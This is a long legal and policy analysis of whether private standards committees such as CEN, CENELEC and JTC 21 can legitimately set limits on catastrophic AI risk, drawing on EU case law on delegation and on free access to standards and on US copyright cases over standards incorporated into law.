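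Vibert's outside experts could catch a bad uplift test that a committee's own members had missed. They would help less if the test were sound and the dispute were about how much uplift to accept. Extra seats for consumer groups could add more values to that dispute, but a few delegates still couldn't say how much risk the public had agreed to bear.

The critics have the stronger case on thresholds, though their argument depends on separating goals from methods, which overlap in practice. A more realistic view is that expertise justifies a technical choice less the closer that choice comes to deciding how much harm people must accept.

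### Applications to AI standards

Recent work on AI has applied these criteria mainly to the AI Act, under which private committees write standards meant to protect fundamental rights as well as safety. On input, De Cooman finds that small companies often lack the money to take part, and that EU rules encouraging wider participation don't give the newcomers a vote. On throughput, he finds too little control by public authorities beforehand and too little review by courts afterwards. On output, he thinks it is too soon to call the AI standards a failure, but he expects they will not be the most effective way to protect fundamental rights.

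Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, go further and argue that no technical standard can certify that an AI system respects fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a judge has to decide them. They still think standards can help spread good practice. They also note that almost 33% of CEN's publications come from ISO and 73% of CENELEC's come from IEC, so any imbalance in the international committees carries over to Europe.

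Their argument from context applies less well to catastrophic risk. Whether a hiring tool discriminates may depend on the employer and the applicants, while a model that could help someone start a pandemic is a danger to everyone. But both subjects share a more basic problem, which is that a committee gives priority to some people's interests over others' whether it picks a definition of fairness or a tolerable number of deaths.

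*Democratic Deficits in Global AI Governance*, a conference paper, accepts that delegating to experts can be legitimate. It judges such delegation by whether the experts are independent of vested interests, whether they reason soundly and have a suitable range of expertise, and whether technical authority is properly balanced with democratic accountability. It finds serious shortcomings in Europe, where over half the members of the responsible committee represent corporate interests. The independence test is a useful addition because a committee could publish every draft and answer every comment even if most of its members worked for the companies its standards would constrain.

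Public authorities could respond by taking more control. In *European standardization in flux*, Hennessy and Mügge (2026) used documents, observation and ten interviews to study how the European Commission influences the bodies that write AI standards. The Commission's methods include legal conditions, funding and informal persuasion, and its staff have taken an unusually active part in working groups, especially on fundamental rights. Hennessy and Mügge warn that such interference could damage the integrity and legitimacy of European standardisation more broadly.

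That risk seems real if officials steer a committee informally, because outsiders then can't tell who made the decision. An elected legislature that sets the limit in public and asks the committee for a test is also exercising political control, but the risk is smaller because voters know whom to blame.

### Catastrophic risk under the three criteria

Output legitimacy is hardest to establish for catastrophic risk, because good results are difficult to tell from good luck. Suppose a committee sets a limit meant to keep the chance of a catastrophe below one in 10,000 a year, but the real chance is one in 100. There would still be about a 90% chance of no catastrophe in the next ten years, compared with 99.9% if the committee had been right. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore very weak evidence that the limit works as intended, and the committee could claim success in both cases.

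Aviation engineers can judge whether a design meets its limit without waiting a billion hours. They test components, combine the failure rates, and investigate near misses. AI developers can likewise test whether safeguards resist attack and report smaller incidents. This evidence can expose a bad standard before a disaster, and a committee that uses it has a better claim to legitimacy than one that doesn't. But it covers only part of the route to harm. No one has reliable figures for how often would-be terrorists fail, and a new model may have abilities that earlier tests didn't look for.

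Participation can't easily fill the gap. Scharpf traces the appeal of consensus to the Roman law maxim that someone who has consented can't complain of an injury. But this applies only to people who consented, and an engineered pandemic could also kill children, people who never use AI, and people in countries with no member on the committee. Scharpf describes a milder version of this problem in the 1990s, when Germany's central bank set interest rates that could put people in France out of work, though nobody there had authorised the decision.

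Consensus can also produce a weak limit. Scharpf uses a simple model of three countries that all dislike having no agreement, which is at 0 on a scale. Their preferred solutions are at 1, 3 and 5, and each accepts only a solution closer to its preference than 0 is. A solution at 3 would leave the countries closest to their preferences overall. But the first country is two steps from 3 and only one from 0, so it refuses, and they settle at 1 unless the others compensate it.

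If the scale measures how strict an AI limit is, the most permissive country decides. ISO's voting rules soften this, since one country can't veto a standard alone, but permissive countries with more than a quarter of the votes could still block anything stricter. The agreed limit might be better than none, but it would be a poor guide to what most of the people at risk would tolerate.

Throughput is the criterion a committee can do most to meet. It could publish its reasons, record dissent, accept moral objections as well as technical ones, and let outsiders appeal. But openness about dangerous capabilities might help an attacker, and free access to the finished standard would reduce ISO's sales. Scharpf adds that negotiators need mutual trust to reach the best bargain and are unlikely to succeed if their talks are fully public, so they can't fully explain the result to the people they represent.

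A committee that improved its procedure in all these ways would deserve more trust on how to run a test. By Schmidt's reasoning, though, good procedure still couldn't make up for results that nobody can check or for the absence of most of the people at risk. To set the limit itself, the committee would need a position closer to the European Central Bank's, with elected governments explicitly deciding to give it that power and having a way to take it back.

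## 2016: the EU's top court treats harmonised standards as part of EU law

Under EU law, the 1958 judgment in *Meroni* limits the decisions that a public authority may hand to an outside body. This limit became more important for standards in 2016, when the Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. The private associations that write these standards may therefore be making law, and it is unclear whether EU law allows anyone to give them that power.

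### Meroni and the limits on delegation

In the 1950s, scrap iron was scarce in the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU. Its executive, the High Authority, wanted to keep the price of local scrap from rising to that of imports, so it made all steel companies that used scrap share the extra cost of importing it. Two private-law bodies in Brussels ran the scheme and set the rate firms paid. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, didn't pay. The High Authority issued enforceable orders for the money in October 1956, and Meroni challenged them, partly because nobody had adequately explained the calculation. The High Authority replied that it had delegated the task and acted through the two bodies.

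The Court annulled the orders. Patrin (2021), in *The Court of Justice in the Archives Project*, sets out its reasoning, which comes down to three conditions for lawful delegation:

- An authority can't hand over powers different from its own. If the High Authority had set the rate itself, it would have had to state reasons and publish data, so the agencies needed the same duties.
- The power must be a clearly defined executive one, and courts must be able to review its use strictly against objective criteria set by the authority.
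- The outside body can't have discretion wide enough to make policy. Its choices would then replace the authority's, which the Court called "an actual transfer of responsibility".

The Court saw the division of power between the Community's institutions as a guarantee for the companies they governed. Giving discretionary power to bodies outside those institutions would have made that guarantee worthless.

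Patrin also went through the Court's newly opened case files, and reports in *Meroni Behind the Scenes* (2021) that big companies mostly managed the agencies and that Meroni claimed the scheme was driving small firms towards collapse. Setting the rate determined how much of the cost each firm had to bear, even though it looked like a technical calculation. A standards committee can be in a similar position when experts from large companies write a test that smaller competitors will have to pass.

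### The short-selling judgment

The EU had about 30 agencies by 2010, and several scholars thought some of them already held more power than *Meroni* allowed. Chamon objected in *EU agencies* (2010) that lawyers were misreading the case. He argued that it concerned bodies set up under private law and didn't transfer easily to agencies the EU had created by regulation.

The Court addressed the question in January 2014, in case C-270/12. A 2012 regulation allowed the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), an EU agency, to restrict short selling in an emergency. Short sellers sell shares they don't own in the hope that the price will fall. The United Kingdom argued that the regulation gave ESMA very broad political discretion. The Advocate General, who gives the Court an independent opinion before it rules, saw a need to weigh the benefits of agencies against the danger of "uncontrollable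 centres of arbitrary power", as quoted in European Law Blog's *The legal limits to 'agencification' in the EU* (2014).

The UK lost. The Court's press release, *The power of the European Securities and Markets Authority to adopt emergency measures* (2014), lists the limits that persuaded the judges. ESMA could act only against a cross-border threat to financial markets or stability, and only if national authorities had done nothing or too little. It had to consider the harm to market efficiency, consult the European Systemic Risk Board and review each measure at least every three months. The Commission could also specify what counted as a threat.

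ESMA still had to judge how serious a threat was, so the Court evidently allowed agencies some discretion, provided their powers were precisely limited and open to judicial review. But *Assessment ECJ Case C 270 12 and relevance for the SRM* (2014) points out that the Court also distinguished ESMA from the private-law bodies in *Meroni*. The Court noted that the EU treaty expressly allows EU agencies to adopt general rules. CEN and CENELEC are private associations and can't rely on that provision, so the judgment helps them less than it helps an EU agency.

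### The New Approach

Standards bodies owe their role in EU law to a decision by national governments in May 1985. Until then, European directives had tried to specify products in detail. *Legal Opinion on the European System of Harmonised Standards* (Dingemann and Kottmann, 2020) quotes the legal scholar Schepel's complaint that these directives took so long to adopt that many were outdated before they took effect.

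Under the New Approach, a law states only the essential requirements, such as that a product must not endanger its users, and CEN, CENELEC and ETSI supply the technical detail in standards. A manufacturer may ignore these standards and prove another way that its product meets the requirements, so the law has to be clear and complete enough for companies to apply without them. In 2011, the Commission considered merging the three bodies into an EU standards agency, but rejected this because of the cost and the difficulty of securing enough expertise.

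The 1988 directive on construction products departed from this pattern. Its essential requirements described finished buildings rather than the materials in them, so in practice the directive depended on standards to set the requirements for materials such as gravel and cement. The Court's main ruling on harmonised standards came from a dispute over one such material.

### Cracked floors in Dublin

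James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, with compacted stone from Irish Asphalt under the floors. After the building was finished, cracks in the floors and ceilings made it unusable. The builder spent €1.5 million on repairs and in 2008 sought compensation from Irish Asphalt.

Ireland's High Court found in 2011 that pyrite, a mineral containing sulphur, had caused the damage. Tests showed that stone taken from the building didn't meet the Irish version of EN 13242:2002, a European standard for such material, particularly in its sulphur content. Irish Asphalt had therefore broken its duty under Irish sales law to supply goods of "merchantable quality", meaning fit for their usual purposes.

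CEN had written the standard under a 1998 request from the Commission, which published a reference to it in the Official Journal in 2003. When Irish Asphalt appealed, Ireland's Supreme Court rejected its arguments under Irish law but referred several questions of EU law to the Court of Justice:

- Could the Court of Justice interpret a harmonised standard at all?
- If so, did James Elliott have to prove the breach with the tests named in the standard, carried out when the stone was made or supplied, or could it use later tests?
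- Did an Irish court have to presume that stone made to the standard was of merchantable quality?
- Did an Irish court have to set aside the sales law because Ireland had never notified it to the Commission as a technical regulation?

Given its earlier answers, the Court didn't need to decide two more questions, about the sulphur limit and the CE mark that shows compliance with EU rules.

### Why the Court could interpret the standard

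National courts can ask the Court of Justice about acts of the EU's "institutions, bodies, offices or agencies", but CEN is none of these. The Advocate General still proposed treating its standards as such acts, because the Commission controlled the drafting closely enough to make it a "controlled" delegation of lawmaking. Medzmariashvili, in *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards*, predicted that if the Court followed this opinion, it would create "a New Approach to the New Approach".

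In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union reached the same result through different reasoning. They relied on earlier cases in which the Court had interpreted the acts of outside bodies because those acts implemented EU law. Without the Court's interpretation, the same rule could mean different things in different countries.

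The Court gave three reasons for treating the standard as part of EU law. Authorities use it to decide whether a product benefits from the presumption of conformity, which allows the product to be sold throughout the EU. The standard gains this effect only when the Commission publishes a reference to it. Although a private body writes the standard, the Commission initiates, manages and monitors the work. The Court accepted that manufacturers could prove compliance by other means but held that this didn't remove the standard's legal effects.

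The comparison with the earlier cases is open to criticism. Those cases involved joint bodies set up under agreements between the European Community and other countries, such as Turkey. Dingemann and Kottmann cite an objection from another scholar, Tovo, that the decisions of such bodies become EU law automatically, whereas a standard must first be published separately by the Commission.

### What "detailed monitoring" meant

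The Court's remark that the Commission must subject CEN's work to "detailed monitoring" has been cited long after the judgment. In the judgment, it describes the terms of the 1998 request. CEN had to submit a work programme for approval and ask the Commission about anything it wanted to add. It also had to report every year, with its latest drafts, and present the final drafts so that the Commission could confirm they complied with the request. The Court used these facts to show how closely the Commission was involved, but it didn't explain how thoroughly the Commission must check other standards.

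Even in this case, the Commission's supervision had a gap. The harmonised standard required users to measure sulphur with another CEN standard, EN 1744-1:1998, which CEN had adopted without a request from the Commission. Whether stone meets a sulphur limit depends on how the sulphur is measured, so a method from outside the supervised process helped determine which stone passed.

The European Commission has since confirmed that it has a general responsibility for "detailed monitoring" of the standard-setting process. It said so in its reply to an inquiry into AI standards that the European Ombudsman opened in September 2025. It also maintained that it can't interfere in the technical content if CEN and CENELEC follow the procedure and their standards match the law's essential requirements.

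### What the Court did not decide

The Court held that the standard didn't bind the Irish courts on how or when to prove that the stone was defective. The courts also didn't have to presume that stone made to the standard was of merchantable quality, and they could go on applying Irish sales law. The directive was meant to remove barriers to trade, so it governed market access and not the terms of private contracts. A product could therefore circulate freely in the EU and still be defective under a contract.

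The Court left larger questions open because nobody had raised them. It didn't decide whether EN 13242:2002 was valid, whether anyone could ask EU judges to annul a harmonised standard, or whether the Commission could lawfully entrust the drafting of one to a private body. It also didn't consider whether people should have free access to standards that form part of EU law, an issue that reached the Court later in *Public.Resource.Org*.

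The EU's institutions disagreed about what the ruling meant. In July 2017, the European Parliament resolved that "standards cannot be seen as EU law", because legislators determine the levels of safety and consumer protection. It also wanted more control over standardisation, but in ways that the European Law Blog (2017) called "diametrically opposed" to the Court's approach. CEN and CENELEC stressed that the Court had confirmed that they are private bodies and that their standards are voluntary.

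### Can anyone challenge a standard in court?

Later judgments distinguished the standard from the Commission's decision to publish a reference to it. In *GGP Italy* (2017), the General Court, the EU's lower court, treated the publication, but not the standard itself, as an act of an EU institution. In *SAKSA* (2018), the Court of Justice repeated that a private organisation, not an EU body, had adopted a CEN standard for diesel fuel.

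The Commission's involvement seems to be decisive. In 2017, the Court refused to interpret rules agreed among private motor insurers' bureaux because no EU institution had taken part in drawing them up, even though EU law referred to the rules.

Someone who objects to a harmonised standard therefore has to challenge it indirectly. A party to a national case can ask the judge to refer a question about what the standard means. Member states can ask the EU courts to annul the Commission's decision to publish a reference to the standard, or its final refusal to publish one. They can also sue if the Commission fails to publish a reference to a standard that meets the legal requirements. After publication, a member state or the European Parliament can lodge a formal objection, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

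These routes are of limited use to someone who thinks a safety limit is too lax. EU law allows private parties to seek annulment only under certain conditions, and a person who bears the same small risk as everyone else may struggle to meet them. A successful case against the Commission would remove the standard's presumption of conformity, but CEN's national members could still sell the standard and companies could still use it.

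Compensation is just as hard to obtain. Dingemann and Kottmann conclude that the EU isn't liable for mistakes in a standard. It can be liable for the Commission's own decisions, such as publishing a standard's reference without checking the standard properly, but claimants would usually fail to show that the breach was serious enough or that it caused their loss. The two lawyers add that more ambitious checks could increase the Commission's liability, because its responsibility extends only as far as its duty to check.

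### The Commission checks more closely

The Commission reacted to *James Elliott* as though the ruling had given it new responsibilities. It moved its publication decisions from the Official Journal's C series, for notices, to the L series, for legislation, and began issuing them as formal legal acts. From mid-2018 it used a new group of outside consultants to check standards. Its requests for standards became more detailed and began to include expiry dates.

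Industry and other stakeholders complained that the new system was slow and cumbersome. In a 2019 consultation, most respondents criticised the consultants, the new format for requests or the way the Commission published its decisions. A CEN-CENELEC list from January 2020 included many standards that the consultants had approved but whose references the Commission had still not published.

Germany's economics ministry commissioned Dingemann and Kottmann's opinion in response to these changes. They argue that the Commission should mostly just compare a standard with the request and the law, and check that the standard is complete and consistent. They read EU law as forbidding the Commission to repeat the committee's work or substitute its own technical rules. This is an advocate's reading, and the regulation doesn't specify how deep the assessment should go.

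For AI, the Commission uses its own officials to check the draft standards. It told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials were registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft harmonised standards for the AI Act. They found problems with the standards' scope, the level of detail in their technical requirements and how they fitted together.

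The officials used a checklist that the Commission had agreed with CEN and CENELEC. It requires standards to leave no room for arbitrary choices, contain reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting legal requirements. These conditions make sense for a test method, but a committee could hardly set an acceptable level of catastrophic risk without interpreting what the law means by "acceptable".

### Is writing harmonised standards an unlawful delegation?

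The case against the system starts with the Court's finding that harmonised standards have legal effects, even though the treaties give the private associations that write them no power to make law. Chamon's reading of *Meroni* may protect EU agencies from challenge, but it doesn't protect CEN and CENELEC, because they are private bodies like the ones in that case. Even Dingemann and Kottmann, who defend the system, doubt that a true delegation of lawmaking to these bodies would satisfy the Court's limits. They also cite a 2019 judgment in which Germany's constitutional court said that transfers of power to bodies outside the treaties must remain narrow exceptions, with specific safeguards for democratic legitimacy.

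They answer that no such delegation has taken place. They take "part of EU law" to mean only that national courts can ask the Court of Justice to interpret a standard. If a standard were law in the full sense, the EU would have to translate it into every official language, state the reasons for it and publish the whole text in the Official Journal. The EU doesn't routinely do any of this, so they conclude that the Court can't have meant to give standards that status. Germany's Federal Administrative Court also read the ruling narrowly in 2018.

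A critic can reply that if a text has legal effects, the lack of reasons may be a defect in the procedure and doesn't prove that the text isn't law. Meroni won its case partly because private agencies had fixed what it owed and nobody had given adequate reasons.

Defenders also point out that the standards are voluntary. Gornet and Maxwell think manufacturers find it difficult or even impossible in practice to choose another route, because a company that ignores the standard has to prove compliance by itself. The AI Act adds to the pressure by letting providers of certain high-risk systems avoid an outside assessment if they apply harmonised standards. Only manufacturers get to choose whether to use a standard. People exposed to the product have no such choice, and governments generally can't impose extra requirements on a product that benefits from the presumption of conformity. Germany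 lost a case in 2014 for doing so with construction products.

The essential requirements are a better defence, because they are supposed to settle the policy before the committee starts work. If a law specifies which injuries a machine must prevent, a judge can check whether the standard prevents them. But the AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable", which gives a judge much less to check a standard against. A committee that decided what "acceptable" meant would be making the policy itself.

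That leaves approval by the Commission. If officials check only that a standard is complete and matches the request, the committee has made the real choice. If they reconsider every technical decision, they can take responsibility for the result, but they would be doing the committee's job, which Dingemann and Kottmann think the law forbids. Chamon saw a similar problem with some EU agencies. The Commission formally took the decision but generally lacked the expertise to assess the agency's advice, so the agency decided in practice.

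These defences are probably enough for most product standards, where the law states a clear aim and the committee works out how to achieve it. They are weaker when the law is vaguer. The Court could have raised the problem in *James Elliott* but didn't, which suggests that it did not want to dismantle a system that had worked since 1985. However, it did not rule that every request to a standards body would be lawful.

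### Two imagined requests

The table shows how the *Meroni* conditions might apply to two invented requests from the Commission to JTC 21, one to "specify a test for dangerous biological capability" and the other to "decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable". No court has applied *Meroni* to anything like these requests.

| Condition | "Specify a test for dangerous biological capability" | "Decide what probability of catastrophe is acceptable" |
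|---|---|---|
| The Commission has the power it passes on | Likely, if a law requires testing and leaves the method to be worked out | Doubtful, unless legislators gave the Commission this choice |
| A court has objective criteria for review | Accuracy, reproducibility and resemblance to the real danger | None in the request |
| The committee has no wide discretion over policy | Achievable, if the request fixes what to measure and against which baseline | Not achievable, because the choice is itself the policy |
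| The committee gives reasons and data | Achievable, though some details may be too dangerous to publish | Reasons are possible, but data can't show which level is right |

The Commission could ask the committee for a test that measures how much a model helps novices compared with having no AI, and that detects a rise in their success rate from 20% to 30% at least nine times in ten. By a standard statistical calculation, the test would need about 390 people in each group. If the committee settled for 40, the test would miss such a rise about four times in five. An expert witness could demonstrate the error, and a judge could conclude that the committee had failed to do what the Commission asked.

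The request would have to be this precise. If it did not specify the baseline, the committee could choose one that allowed a series of small increases in danger. The test could then conceal a policy choice, as the contribution rate did in *Meroni*.

Suppose two committees receive the request for an acceptable probability. The first chooses 1 in 10,000 a year and the second 1 in a million. For a catastrophe that would kill ten million people, those limits allow an average of 1,000 and ten expected deaths a year. The stricter limit might also keep useful models off the market. A judge could check the multiplication but could not tell from the request which committee had made a mistake. Limits in other industries wouldn't settle the matter, because they also vary enormously.

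More expertise wouldn't solve this problem. Costa, a lecturer at City Law School, quotes a ruling in *Pfizer*, a case about an antibiotic in animal feed: scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for exercising public authority.

A defender might reply that the Commission would still have to approve the figure. If it seriously reconsidered the figure and gave its own reasons, responsibility would return to a public authority and the committee's proposal would be closer to advice. Checking only format and consistency before approval wouldn't achieve this. The Commission would also need the power to make such a choice.

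Legislators could avoid much of the difficulty by setting the probability themselves and asking the committee for a method to show that a model stays below it. The committee would still have some discretion, because estimates of catastrophic risk are so uncertain that the choice of method could change the result by a large factor. The request could reduce that discretion by specifying how to treat uncertainty, for example by requiring developers to use the upper end of the estimated range.

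If legislators wanted an expert body to choose the probability, an EU agency would be easier to defend than JTC 21. They could limit the agency's power as they limited ESMA's, with conditions for its use, duties to consult and regular reviews. But ESMA's task was to respond to threats the law had described, and its measures were temporary. An agency told only to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable would have far more freedom than the Court approved for ESMA in 2014.

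## 2018 to 2026: court cases over free access to standards with legal force

The *James Elliott* ruling made harmonised standards part of EU law in 2016, but readers usually still had to buy them from a national standards body, because the standards bodies claim copyright in the text. Fortuna's *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies' funding* quotes Michael Veale, a professor at University College London, who says all the standards behind a single law can cost up to hundreds of euros. If a harmonised standard limited catastrophic risk, the people exposed might have to pay to find out how much risk a committee had accepted on their behalf.

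### The request for four standards

In 2018, two non-profit groups asked the Commission for four CEN harmonised standards that supported EU laws on toy safety and chemicals. The groups were Right to Know and Public.Resource.Org, through which the American activist Carl Malamud campaigns for free access to legal texts. They relied on Regulation 1049/2001, which gives the public a right to documents held by EU institutions. However, an institution must refuse a request if disclosure would harm someone's commercial interests, including intellectual property, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. The Commission refused because of CEN's copyright.

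The groups went to the EU's General Court and relied on *James Elliott*. They argued that if the standards were part of EU law, copyright could not protect them and everyone should be able to read them for free. The court rejected this in 2021. It found no public interest that justified harming CEN's business, and left it to national courts to decide whether a standard qualifies for copyright.

On appeal, Advocate General Medina proposed in June 2023 that harmonised standards should have no copyright protection. On 5 March 2024, in case C-588/21 P, the Court of Justice also sided with the two groups, but on narrower grounds. *Is it really all about the money?* (Kanevskaia, 2024) sets out the Court's reasoning. The rule of law requires that everyone can consult EU law free of charge, and a harmonised standard can specify people's rights and obligations under EU law. Companies often have little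 practical choice but to follow the standard. Anyone challenging a product that benefits from the presumption of conformity has to prove that the product breaches the standard or that the standard is inadequate. The Court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure and annulled the Commission's refusal.

For members of the public, the strongest part of this reasoning is the point about the burden of proof. A parent who suspects that a toy is dangerous can hardly show that it breaches a standard she can't read, or that the standard itself is too lax.

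Kanevskaia points out that the Court didn't weigh CEN's lost income against the benefit to readers. Once it had found an overriding public interest, the exception for commercial interests no longer applied.

### What the 2024 judgment left open

The Court did not rule on copyright. On the day of the judgment, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC emphasised this in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024). The groups' lawyers, by contrast, predicted "a full reset of the European Standardisation System", because national bodies would no longer be able to sell documents that the Commission had to give away.

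If standards remain under copyright, a campaigner may be able to read a standard for free but still need a licence to republish it or put a translation online. Kanevskaia adds that the Court didn't specify who must provide access or how, and didn't require the Commission to print whole standards in the Official Journal.

She also notes a tension in copyrighting law. Legislators shouldn't need a financial incentive to legislate, and one could undermine their independence. But industry experts contribute their own ideas to standards, and some might stop if nobody could own the result. It is unclear why the standards bodies, rather than these experts, should hold the copyright.

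### The cigarette test

A Dutch dispute about cigarettes raised the harder question of whether people can refuse to accept a measurement method that the law names but the EU never published. A 2014 EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that cigarettes may emit, and requires laboratories to measure them using the methods in particular ISO standards. This makes those standards mandatory, unlike harmonised standards.

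In 2018, the Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation asked the Dutch product safety authority to ensure that filter cigarettes met the limits. The authority refused, and the foundation went to court. It objected to the ISO method, which doesn't take enough account of how smokers cover part of the filter. Suppose the limit for some substance were 10 milligrams, and a cigarette emitted 8 with the filter uncovered but 16 with it partly covered. Legislators would have chosen the limit, but the method would determine whether the cigarette could stay on the market.

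The Rotterdam District Court referred the matter to the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2022 in case C-160/20. According to Kanevskaia, the Court held that, for legal certainty, ISO standards could not bind the general public unless the EU had published them in the Official Journal. The Rotterdam court then decided that the ISO method was not enforceable against the foundation and was inconsistent with the directive, and ordered the authority to reconsider.

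On appeal, the foundation faced the Dutch government and companies from the Philip Morris, British American Tobacco and JT International groups. By then, everyone involved had read the ISO standards. The appeal court asked the Court of Justice whether the foundation could still rely on the lack of publication.

The Grand Chamber held on 21 April 2026, in case C-155/24, that access to ISO standards made mandatory by EU law must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". Because the EU imposes the obligations, it must pay for this access, according to the Court's press release (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026)). If someone such as the foundation asks an EU institution for the standards, the public interest in disclosure prevails over the standards body's intellectual property. The guarantee is meant to let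 the people the law protects check whether companies comply.

The foundation nevertheless lost on the point it cared about most, its claim that the lack of publication entitled it to use another method. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest April 2026* (2026) explains that the right to read a standard is separate from the question of whom it binds. The claim failed because all the parties had seen the official text and could rely on it in court.

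Better access can therefore strengthen a standard's legal force. The foundation's argument depended on the official text being unavailable, but the foundation had in fact obtained it. If the EU now provides free access to everyone, future challengers won't be able to use this argument either. To get a different cigarette test, the foundation would have to persuade the EU to change the method.

An AI law could create the same difficulty. It might forbid developers to release a model that raises novices' success rate at a dangerous task by more than five percentage points, and name a standard that defines the test. A campaigner who read the standard might discover that participants get only one hour with the model, although a real attacker would have months. She could publicly criticize the test, but under the reasoning in the tobacco case a court would probably still apply it.

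### ISO and IEC sue the Commission

On 27 September 2024, the Commission decided to grant requests from the public for access to some ISO and IEC international standards. ISO and IEC think the Commission applied the 2024 ruling too widely, and on 6 December they asked the General Court to annul the decision (case T-631/24). The court does not appear to have ruled by December 2026.

In *International Electrotechnical Commission and ISO v Commission* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), ISO and IEC argue that the 2024 judgment covered only European harmonised standards, and that the Commission should have consulted them and separately assessed the public interest in disclosing international standards. They also invoke the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, and argue that WTO members don't expect the two bodies to work for free.

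They also make a property claim, accusing the Commission of depriving them of their copyright without fair compensation and of offering the standards to people anywhere in the world, including people not subject to EU law.

The tobacco judgment weakens ISO and IEC's case in one respect, because the Court found an overriding public interest in disclosing certain ISO standards. But EU law had made those standards mandatory, so the General Court could treat other international standards differently. The judgment may even help ISO and IEC on compensation, since it makes the EU responsible for the costs of access.

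The outcome could also affect European AI standards, since many European standards come from ISO and IEC. If ISO and IEC win, they could use the judgment to resist free access to any European AI standards that reproduce their text.

### Free to read, but not to download

National standards bodies responded to the 2024 ruling by setting up websites where people can read standards for free. At first, these covered only the four standards from the court case, according to IBF Solutions, a firm that advises on product compliance. The selection has since grown, but it is still largely incomplete in Germany, where DIN, the national body, offered 446 harmonised standards for free in 2026.

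KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standardisation, reports in *The end of the “paywall” for standards?* that CEN and CENELEC were responsible for 24,982 European standards in the first quarter of 2026, of which 3,614, or about 14%, were harmonised. By that count, DIN's free collection covers roughly one in eight harmonised standards.

DIN lets people read these standards on screen but charges them to download or print a copy. Kanevskaia doubts whether this gives people the "widest possible access" required under Regulation 1049/2001. The 2026 requirement that access be "effective" may raise the same issue. Reading on screen is probably enough for someone checking a single limit, but it is a poor way for a researcher to compare how fifty standards treat the same hazard, particularly if she needs to share the texts with colleagues.

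### What sales pay for

Standards bodies argue that selling standards pays for developing them, so taxpayers do not have to. Pauley made this case for the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which writes American fire and electrical codes, in testimony to a US House committee. On this view, free copies would gradually reduce the money available to update safety rules, leaving the public worse off.

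On the available figures, this argument looks weaker for harmonised standards than for standards in general. Kanevskaia cites an estimate that CEN gets only about 4.6% of its financing from sales of harmonised standards. The Commission also subsidises the European bodies, which can still sell standards that aren't harmonised. DIN's licensing and sales arm told KAN that the ruling had not yet caused any financial harm, though it attributed this partly to the European bodies' narrow interpretation of "access".

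But CEN's figure may understate the problem, because the national bodies sell the standards and set the prices. A small national body could depend heavily on sales even if CEN doesn't. DIN no longer considers document sales a viable main source of income, because customers increasingly expect standards to be free. It had begun looking for alternatives before the ruling.

Each alternative could give somebody else influence over the standards:

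| Source of money | Example | Possible drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of standards | DIN's charge for downloads | People who can't pay are less able to use the text |
| Taxes | Slovenia's funding of its standards body | The government may gain influence over the committee |
| Membership fees | ETSI, whose standards are free | High fees can keep out charities and consumer groups |
| Sponsors | Ministries and trade associations that pay for free access at DIN | Sponsors may favour standards that suit them |
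| Certification and training | The British, French and Spanish bodies | The body earns money from checks against its own standards |

DIN has stayed out of certification to protect its position as a neutral moderator. This concern for neutrality seems reasonable for ordinary standards and would matter more for a limit on catastrophic AI risk. A standards body that replaced its sales income with sponsorship from AI developers would remove the paywall but give people a new reason to distrust the limit. Public funding is easier to defend when the government already takes responsibility for the limit, because the voters who pay for the text can also hold the government to account for it.

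### The American cases

In the United States, governments often make a private standard binding by naming it in a law or regulation, a practice called incorporation by reference. Federal regulations require such standards to be "reasonably available" to interested parties. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025) traces more than 40 years of litigation over whether the organisations that wrote the standards can still stop others from copying them.

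The clearest victory for free access came in *Veeck* in 2002. Peter Veeck posted the building codes of two Texas towns on a non-commercial website, and the private organisation that wrote the codes objected. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the codes entered the public domain when they became law. It reasoned that nobody can own the law, and that copyright didn't protect the codes because they had become facts about what the law required. Six judges dissented.

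Other appeals courts had already been more cautious. In 1994, the Second Circuit let a publisher keep its copyright in a guide to used-car values that state insurance rules relied on. The court worried that ending the copyright might amount to taking private property without compensation. The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result for the American Medical Association's medical procedure codes, partly because non-profit organisations had warned that they couldn't keep writing standards without copyright.

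In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that copyright doesn't cover works that judges and legislators create as part of their official duties. Malamud's group had copied Georgia's annotated legal code, including notes that the company LexisNexis had written for a state commission, which the Court treated as an arm of the legislature. The Court relied on the principle that "no one can own the law," but its rule depends on who wrote the text, so it doesn't by itself cover standards written by private committees. Lower courts that have since addressed the point have let standards bodies keep their copyright.

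Federal agencies can't claim copyright in their own work, so anyone can copy NIST's guidance on AI. But an AI risk threshold written by a private committee could stay under copyright even after a state adopted it as law.

Courts have increasingly relied on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much was copied, and the effect on the market. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*, several standards bodies sued Malamud's group in 2013 for posting their standards online. A district court eventually found fair use for 184 of the 217 standards, including all those the government had incorporated word for word. In 2023, the appeals court for the District of Columbia agreed that posting incorporated standards for non-commercial purposes is fair use. The judges thought free copies would probably reduce demand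 but found the evidence of actual harm inconclusive.

In April 2026, the Third Circuit considered a business that did much the same thing. UpCodes publishes building rules online for free and charges for extra tools. It had posted ten ASTM standards that formed part of a building code adopted in Philadelphia and elsewhere. The court refused to order their removal while the case continued, because UpCodes's fair use defence was likely to succeed. Copying each standard in full was reasonable because a builder has to read all of it to comply with the code.

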